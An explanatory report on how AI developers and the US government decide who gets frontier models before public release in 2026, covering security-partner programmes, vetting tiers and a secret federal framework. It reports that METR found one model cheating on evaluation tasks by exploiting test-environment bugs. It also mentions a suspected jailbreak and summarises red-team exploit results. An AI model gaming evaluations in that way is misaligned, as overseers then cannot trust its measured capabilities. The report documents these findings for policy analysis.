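# Early access to frontier AI models: who gets it, what leaks and whether it is fair

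## What is tiered early access, and why is it used?

Tiered early access means giving a new AI model to selected groups, one after another, before the public can use it. The members of each group, or tier, get access at the same time and on the same conditions. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Early access can mean use of the model or confidential knowledge about it. The early period starts when the first person outside the company gets access and ends with general release.

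Developers can restrict what recipients disclose in two ways. Under an embargo, a recipient such as a journalist gets information early and agrees not to publish it before a set time. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a recipient, such as a tester, to reveal what they learn. It often has no end date, so the tester may never be free to describe what they saw.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026

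In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but published only a much smaller version because it was worried about misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the likely misuses. The published versions grew from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI called this "staged release" and also shared the bigger versions privately, so that outside researchers could study them before the public got them. By August four research institutions were working with the full-size model, and OpenAI had published its model-sharing contract for others to reuse. Research during this period included a Cornell experiment in which 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles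 credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Staged release did little to keep the technology exclusive to OpenAI, which by August had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

OpenAI gave the public weaker versions of GPT-2 first, whereas in the restricted releases of 2026 developers limited who could use a strong model. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to partners doing defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited group of businesses in September. Futurum Group observed in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that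 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now reserve their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users. "Early" is a slightly misleading word for access to those versions, because most people may never get them.

### One release, step by step

The developer's own staff get access first. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which a developer sets out how it tested a model, what faults it found and what safeguards it added. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, during monitored internal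 use. This is a fairly good argument for staged access, since some faults take weeks of ordinary work to show up.

Government testers usually get access next. Several countries have government AI safety or security institutes that test advanced models, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, the company showed the US government its release plans and the models' capabilities before opening GPT-5.6 to anyone else on 26 June 2026. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI then tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. US law requires none of this, and Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*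 (2026), asks only for a voluntary framework.

Private and nonprofit evaluators also get early access, alongside governments. Some are red-teamers, who deliberately attack a model to find its faults before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes results from METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as well as UK AISI. Tiers can differ in what their members receive as well as when they receive it, and these testers often get something that ordinary users never will. SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, worked on two unfinished versions of Sol with the system's biological content filters switched off. UK AISI could read the model's full written reasoning.

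Partners and customers come next. About 20 organisations got GPT-5.6 in the June preview, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. OpenAI calls them "trusted partners", its term for organisations chosen to receive a model before general release. Commercial previews can be shorter and less formal. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how the legal-software firm Harvey, the shopping platform Shopify and two makers of app-building tools, bolt.new and Lovable, got Claude Opus 4.6 a few days before everyone else. They cleared their calendars, ran the model on their hardest real problems, and worked out whether they could offer it to their users at launch.

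Reviewers, people with an audience who try the model and describe it, are the last group to get access before the public. *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (Axios, 2026) reports that early testers were praising the model on X on the eve of its release. One of them, Pietro Schirano, wrote that he had been testing it "for months". He runs an AI company, MagicPath, so customers and reviewers can be hard to tell apart.

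The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. General release can itself happen in stages. *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (Michael Dukakis Institute, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as going first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through OpenAI's own interface and two cloud services.

This order is a simplification, because Schirano's months of testing must have started well before the June preview, and CAISI was still testing while the partners were using the model.

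### What developers give early

"Early access" covers using a model before its release, knowing what it can do and knowing when it will come out. Somebody can have any one of these without the others. They leak by different routes, and how valuable each one is depends on who has it.

Using the model is the most valuable part of early access, because a recipient can produce things with it. Irregular, a security firm, tested whether Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware, and it succeeded in 19 of 197 attempted challenges. One flaw it found, in a widely deployed database system, let users with read-only permission change and delete data. An evaluator who does this work ends the early access period with information that attackers would pay for, even if nobody copies the model.

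How badly access can leak depends on where the model runs. If it stays on the developer's computers, a recipient can share a login or pass on outputs, but the developer can cut off access. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, complained before GPT-5.6 launched that he had had access to it and then lost it. The developer can't cut off access if the weights leak, because anyone who has these learned numbers that make up the model, and enough computing power, can run it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including the power to monitor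 it, limit it, update its safeguards or shut it down.

People can learn how capable a model is without having access to it. In a UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. An official who had read only that result would have known, before the market did, roughly how much more capable the new model was. A rival lab could use this information to revise its plans, and an investor could use it to revise a price. Anyone who has the information can pass it on in a single sentence, and no developer can revoke it. The main protection is probably that outsiders have trouble telling a true report from the many rumours that circulate before any launch.

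The release date is the smallest secret and seems to be the hardest to keep, because engineers, press officers, cloud providers and customers all have to prepare for it. On 25 June 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, the news site The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the limited rollout in a memo to employees. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), repeated the report and added details from its own source. Knowing the date in advance helps a competitor who is choosing when to launch, or a trader who expects the launch to move share prices, but the information loses its value on the day of release.

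### Why developers stage their releases

One reason is to find faults while few people can run into them. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and METR decided that its usual headline score was not a robust measure of what Sol could do. In the June preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking and biology also blocked people doing legitimate security work, who often ask very similar questions.

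It is harder to judge how much customers contribute to this. Anthropic writes that their assessments directly shape the version it ships, but its account of the Opus 4.6 preview includes no example of a fault that a customer found and Anthropic fixed. One Shopify engineer said that, unusually, he had no substantial feedback to give.

Staging can also give defenders time to repair software that recent models are able to attack. Anthropic had Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use it while defenders are still writing, testing and distributing repairs. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), by the programmer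 Simon Willison, traces one repair that resulted from early access. Anthropic had reported a way to crash servers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The maintainers published a fix to the 27-year-old code on 25 March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave the same reason for staging the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get it first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

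But the argument only covers defenders who have early access. A small software project without it gets no head start and has to hope that someone with access will find its flaws and report them.

Limited computing capacity is another motive, though there is less public evidence for it. OpenAI cited capacity when it restricted an especially fast version of Sol, running on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, to selected customers. It did not give that reason for the June preview, which took place at the US government's request. Fortune (2026) counted that preview as the second time in a month that worries about capability had kept a leading lab's best model from general release.

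Early access also generates publicity. Willison supported Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, but said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". Anthropic also turned its friendlier preview of Opus 4.6 into a feature article in which a Lovable engineer compared getting the model to Christmas. In the days before GPT-5.6 came out, Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees and that independent review was limited. In a more mixed early review, the investor Matt Shumer called GPT-5.6 amazing but still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for almost every task he tried.

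### Leakage and unfairness

Staged access has two main drawbacks. The first is leakage. Each new tier adds people who can talk and logins that thieves can steal, and it gives people more reason to guess at what is coming. A developer that wants more testers therefore has to accept a larger risk that information about the model gets out before its faults are fixed.

The second is unfairness to those who wait. OpenAI objected that the process it went through in June keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses and cyber defenders who need them. The law firm Fenwick warned companies in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner were still undefined and could affect competition. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had already proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide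 who gets a model early, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

Official statistics, financial markets and science journalism are useful comparisons because officials, regulators and editors in those fields have spent decades deciding who may see information early and dealing with leaks. The main difference is that a model, unlike a fixed statistic that becomes public within hours, is a tool that its first recipients can keep using until others get access.

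## Who gets a model before the public, and who picks them?

Developers pick almost everyone who gets a model before the public. The main exceptions are in security work, where the US government has begun to help choose recipients, and where Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications under published rules. No such rules cover evaluators, launch customers and reviewers, who usually depend on a relationship with the company for access.

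### Government institutes, evaluators and red-teamers

A government institute gets a model to test it, and may see more than a paying user ever will. UK AISI, for example, read GPT-5.6 Sol's full written reasoning. The institute isn't guaranteed a set amount of time. The US framework gives officials up to 30 days to vet a model before release, but developers take part voluntarily. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government was still designing this vetting when the first models went through it in June 2026. A country usually has only one institute, so the developer's main choice is which countries to invite.

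Other government bodies get a model to use as a tool. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos Preview. Like a bank or software company with early access, they look for security holes in systems they care about, and nobody expects them to publish an assessment of the model.

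Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio may get access before anyone else outside the company, because developers sometimes want them to test unfinished versions. Their contracts determine what they may publish and whether they are paid. There is no public list of qualifications that entitles a testing organisation to a model. Individual red-teamers are in much the same position and typically have to sign an NDA. Developers rarely explain why they chose one person over another.

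### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented case of early access for security partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sell security software (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, Mythos Preview, to use on their own systems and on open-source code. By the announcement, many partners had been using it for several weeks. The launch partners had to use it only for defensive work and share what they learned with the wider industry, as Nolan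 (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*.

Organisations with early access paid little or nothing at first. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first fifty or so organisations had shared them equally. After the credits, Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is about three times what it now charges for its best public model.

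Anthropic gave open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely available code that large companies rely on, both money and a route to the model. It donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security projects, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers who wanted Mythos Preview could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation welcomed all this as help against a possible flood of AI-discovered flaws, but it was hardly a neutral judge, since it was a launch partner and the channel for the larger donation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of Claude credits, so it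 pays for finding and fixing flaws with Claude but not for the maintainers' own time.

Anthropic explained its choice of partners more fully on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours software suppliers over the organisations that use their software. A single hospital would fall far short, but a company that writes the records system for thousands of hospitals might qualify, and one repair to that system would protect all of them.

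That seems a sensible way to get the most protection from a small number of invitations. But Anthropic makes the estimates itself and has not published them, so an organisation it rejected can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or whether Anthropic admitted others that were also below it. Before getting access, the new partners also had to meet security requirements that the June announcement did not list.

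All eleven named partners in the first group have their headquarters in the US, and Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented. The June group covered those industries and came from more than 15 countries. Hall mentions Samsung among the reported additions in *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases*.

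*A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*, from Tech Brew, relays an Axios report, published weeks after the launch, that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to the model. CISA helps protect critical infrastructure in the US, so its absence is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the programme. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government networks, was already using the model, and so were some unauthorised outsiders. However, Anthropic and the administration were in a legal dispute at the time, and the decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. Tech Brew also pointed out that nobody outside had a full list of participants.

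Most organisations could not apply for Mythos Preview through a form, so those that wanted it lobbied for access. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they lobbied behind the scenes for two months, and that more than 200 companies and governments had access after the June expansion.

The partners admitted in April had at least nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone on 9 June. The organisations that joined on 2 June had a week at most, and some must have spent part of it meeting the security requirements. After 9 June, they still had a version with fewer limits on security work.

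### Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted users

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. The two share the same base model, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains, but Mythos 5 has looser safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Within days, Anthropic took both offline in response to a government directive, and Mythos 5 came back first.

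When the safeguards flag a request to Fable as risky, a less capable model usually responds instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work.

Anthropic kept the split for its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 now go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Outside these fields, the two versions are close to interchangeable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. It gives only Mythos scores for its two cybersecurity benchmarks. A financial analyst therefore loses very little by having only Fable, while a security researcher without approval may have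 an older model answer many of their requests.

### How to qualify for Mythos

On 6 October Anthropic replaced lobbying with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply if they have a paid plan and government-issued photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. They must also use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and at least every seven days they must replace the digital keys that connect their programs to Claude. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only about fifty organisations had Mythos Preview in April, but by December individual bug hunters could apply for its successor.

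The middle tier, Red Team Access, lets users run authorised break-in tests and write working attacks. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm without an established accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and supplies recent evidence of its work. Anthropic publishes these requirements in unusual detail, but meeting them does not guarantee approval. It aims to decide within two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower.

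The top tier, Specialized Access, is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and interbank payments. It allows 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no deadline.

Existing Glasswing members move into this top tier automatically. Anthropic chose many of them because they run or supply critical systems, but it tells applicants that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for Specialized Access and that most such operators should take Defense Access. A water company that Anthropic invited in June may therefore hold a higher tier than an identical one that applied in October.

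Anthropic keeps considerable control in every tier. By default, enrolled users must let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

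### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let individuals apply much sooner. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's reasoning is that the same hacking tool can serve attack or defence, so access should depend on who is using it (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*).

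But most of those people did not get OpenAI's strongest hacking tools. Since August the programme has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users ordinary models that refuse fewer security requests, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for hacking work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built the test around requests that its general models are supposed to refuse, so Blue could still be useful for everyday defence, but users need Red for most of this advanced work.

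Individuals can normally get only Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI says it also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It gives no thresholds, so applicants can't tell what would be enough. It says a purchase or commercial contract cannot guarantee access.

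OpenAI applies standard safeguards to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, unless the user has Red, so Blue makes no difference to refusals. Red users need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model. An independent researcher can therefore apply for Anthropic's newest restricted model but has no ordinary way to get access to OpenAI's, although OpenAI was the first of the two to try to attract individuals.

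Daybreak has also become a way to get general models early. The first organisations to get GPT-6 Astra came from Daybreak, and ordinary paying users had to wait some days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that joined to scan its code for flaws could therefore also get early use of all Astra's other capabilities.

Organisations that can't pay may get help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but promises neither funding nor a timetable. Others can benefit indirectly, since security vendors in OpenAI's partner programme build its models into products for their customers. OpenAI contacts vendors whose work it considers "a good fit", but doesn't define the phrase.

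### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google started later than the other two and on a larger scale than Glasswing, launching its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The first model they received was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which is designed to find and repair software flaws.

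Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track who uses the model and may not share or resell it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds that the company runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those without one towards becoming a customer. Applicants apparently have to be Google customers already, whereas under OpenAI's rule a purchase does not secure access.

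Google also put Fairwind partners first for Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model when announced on 28 October, but they did not all get access at once. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* describes a release that started with a subset of cyber defenders and was to expand gradually to other trusted partners. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing. It promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

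The public waited thirteen days for Carbon, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) describes the earlier recipients only as cybersecurity companies. Their advantage was getting access earlier, since the same named model then went to the public, whereas Mythos users keep a version that the public never gets.

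### Customers, benchmark firms and reviewers

Commercial customers usually get a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Harvey and Shopify had Claude Opus 4.6 for a few days, and the roughly 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview had thirteen days. The US government had approved those partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). By September, companies were competing to become "trusted partners" of the government's own programme, though few people understood how it worked, The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

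When the developer chooses who gets early access, it has more reason to pick a customer who will say something useful in public. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber early to what it called "trusted customer partners" and printed praise from one of them in the launch announcement. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of on-and-off effort. He may well be right, but OpenAI had selected this customer for both early access and quotation, and readers had no way of knowing how the other early customers had fared.

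Benchmark firms run standard tests on models and publish rankings, so a developer benefits from having their results ready at launch. TrustList reports that Artificial Analysis, one such firm, had scored Carbon by 29 October, when it listed no public API for the model. Google presumably gave the firm access at least twelve days before the general release. The firm's testing can still be independent, but a benchmark firm without early access would have had to publish almost two weeks later. Google has not explained how it chooses which firms get early access.

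Reviewers have the least formal arrangement. Pietro Schirano could test GPT-5.6 for months, while Theo Browne lost his access before launch, and OpenAI publishes no rule that explains the difference. In one open call, Google invited "power users" to apply for a limited number of places testing unreleased features in its Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. That programme covers features, so its testers do not necessarily get an unreleased model.

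### The groups compared

| Group | What it gets | How early | Main conditions | Who pays | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | A model to test, sometimes with its full reasoning | Varies; up to 30 days under the US framework | Developers take part voluntarily | No fee disclosed | None on which countries to invite |
| Contracted evaluators | Finished or unfinished versions, sometimes without filters | Varies; can precede the final version | Contract limits what they publish | Depends on the contract | None |
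| Individual red-teamers | A model to attack | Varies | Typically an NDA | Depends on the agreement | None |
| Glasswing partners, April to June 2026 | Mythos Preview | At least nine weeks before Fable 5 for the first group, a week at most for the second | Defensive use; security requirements | Anthropic, through credits; then the partner | A broad one, from June |
| Anthropic's verified security users | Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards | No public release of this version | Identity and security checks; data retention by default | The user | Detailed, but approval not guaranteed |
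| OpenAI's Daybreak users | Fewer refusals; specialised models in Red | Some days for GPT-6 Astra | Identity and security checks; internal use only | The user, with some subsidies | Factors without thresholds |
| Google's Fairwind partners | Specialised models; early use of Carbon | Up to 13 days for Carbon | Background checks; security staff only | Not stated | Priority groups without thresholds |
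| Commercial customers | A nearly finished model | A few days to two weeks | Set privately | Often unclear; many give feedback or a quotation | None |
| Benchmark firms | A model to score | At least 12 days for Carbon | Set privately | Not disclosed | None |
| Reviewers | A model or a new feature | Days to months | Embargo or NDA in some cases | Not disclosed | Only a general call for Gemini app testers |

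## How much say does the US government have over who goes first?

Formally, the US government can only ask a developer to show it a model early and to agree on who gets it next, but its actual influence has been much greater since June 2026. That month Anthropic took two models offline after an order from the Commerce Department, and two weeks later OpenAI dropped a planned public launch at the government's request. The White House has kept its rules for early access secret, so outsiders know about them mainly from the executive order behind them, people who attended briefings, and a lawsuit.

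### What Executive Order 14409 contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which covers early access, gave officials 60 days to produce a test for dangerous hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for handling models that have it. The text published by the White House puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in charge.

A model that scores above a certain threshold on a classified benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the White House's national cyber director. Officials share results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model scored but has no right to know. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking would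 apparently fall outside the order.

Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, and can work with them to select the trusted partners that get the model next. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These help protect the developer against a careless or dishonest official giving its valuable secrets to a competitor.

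Under the order, the government's early access of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The partners' own early period comes next, and the order sets no limit on it. If officials used all 30 days and partners then had the model for 13, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it 43 days after the government did. Many reports get the 30 days slightly wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, for example, counts them back from public release. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

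The order gives little guidance on choosing partners. Their early access should "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", but "secure innovation" could justify inviting almost any company. Section 2 is more specific about who needs help. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

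Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, so officials can still use powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days.

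### Anthropic's shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview

The Commerce Department used one of those other powers on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. Export controls normally restrict what companies send abroad, but this directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the US and even if they worked for Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* reports that Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

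The dispute was partly about a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which foreign adversaries might have exploited. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the directive to three days after Fable 5's launch. The shutdown lasted nineteen days. A group of cybersecurity leaders organised by Alex Stamos asked the administration to reverse the directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", but noted that Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

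This was a recall rather than a pre-release review, because Fable 5 was already on sale. Officials had not yet written the framework under which Anthropic might have shown them the model before release.

On 26 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that GPT-5.6 was getting a limited preview at the government's request, "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this sort of process "the long-term default" but thought that cooperating was the best way to get the model to everyone else.

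At first it was unclear how much the government did to choose the 20 or so preview partners. Reporters called the partners "approved", but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it sent a list and nobody objected. Records that came to light in October support the reporters. From 25 June, the day before the preview, officials were sending AI labs messages that identified trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access". The public description of these messages does not name the model, but the date fits GPT-5.6.

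Under the order's sequence, the government has a model to itself before any partner gets it, but in the preview the partners used GPT-5.6 while CAISI was still testing it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, and the public got it the next day.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework just in time for the order's 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on 4 August with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Nvidia staff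 also took part.

People briefed on those meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test results more relevant to what the public will get but leaves less time to fix any problems the officials find.

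The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap for security, since nobody can recall those copies. The government may have had little choice, because some of the strongest open models come from China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said a voluntary American framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The Daily Signal later reported, in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, that officials were thinking of including open models.

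The secrecy added to the confusion over trusted partners in September, when The Information said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". On 9 September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework. They wrote in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the review process "must be public". Smaller and open-source developers also complained that they had not read the rules, while the big companies had.

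### What the lawsuit has revealed

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

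Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework itself, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal basis for the process, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. But it had to describe each one, and these descriptions are the best evidence so far of how the process works. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by the small news site Bot Mutiny, goes through them.

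One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September about cleared partners. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. So it seems that developers propose their own customers and officials clear some or all of them. If so, a company that wants early access first needs a relationship with a developer, and lobbying the White House would probably not be enough.

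Officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so ten weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, so the clearances almost certainly covered at least one other model. The descriptions don't indicate how many names officials rejected, if any, and a government that rejects half of a developer's list has far more say than one that approves every name.

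The last record is a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes discussion of the government's legal authority. Officials cited it as their record on the legal basis for the framework and the clearinghouse. Protect Democracy (2026) argues that the executive branch has asserted new powers over AI models without disclosing them. A draft written before the process began is weak support for clearing named customers, though the government may have legal advice elsewhere that it did not find in its search.

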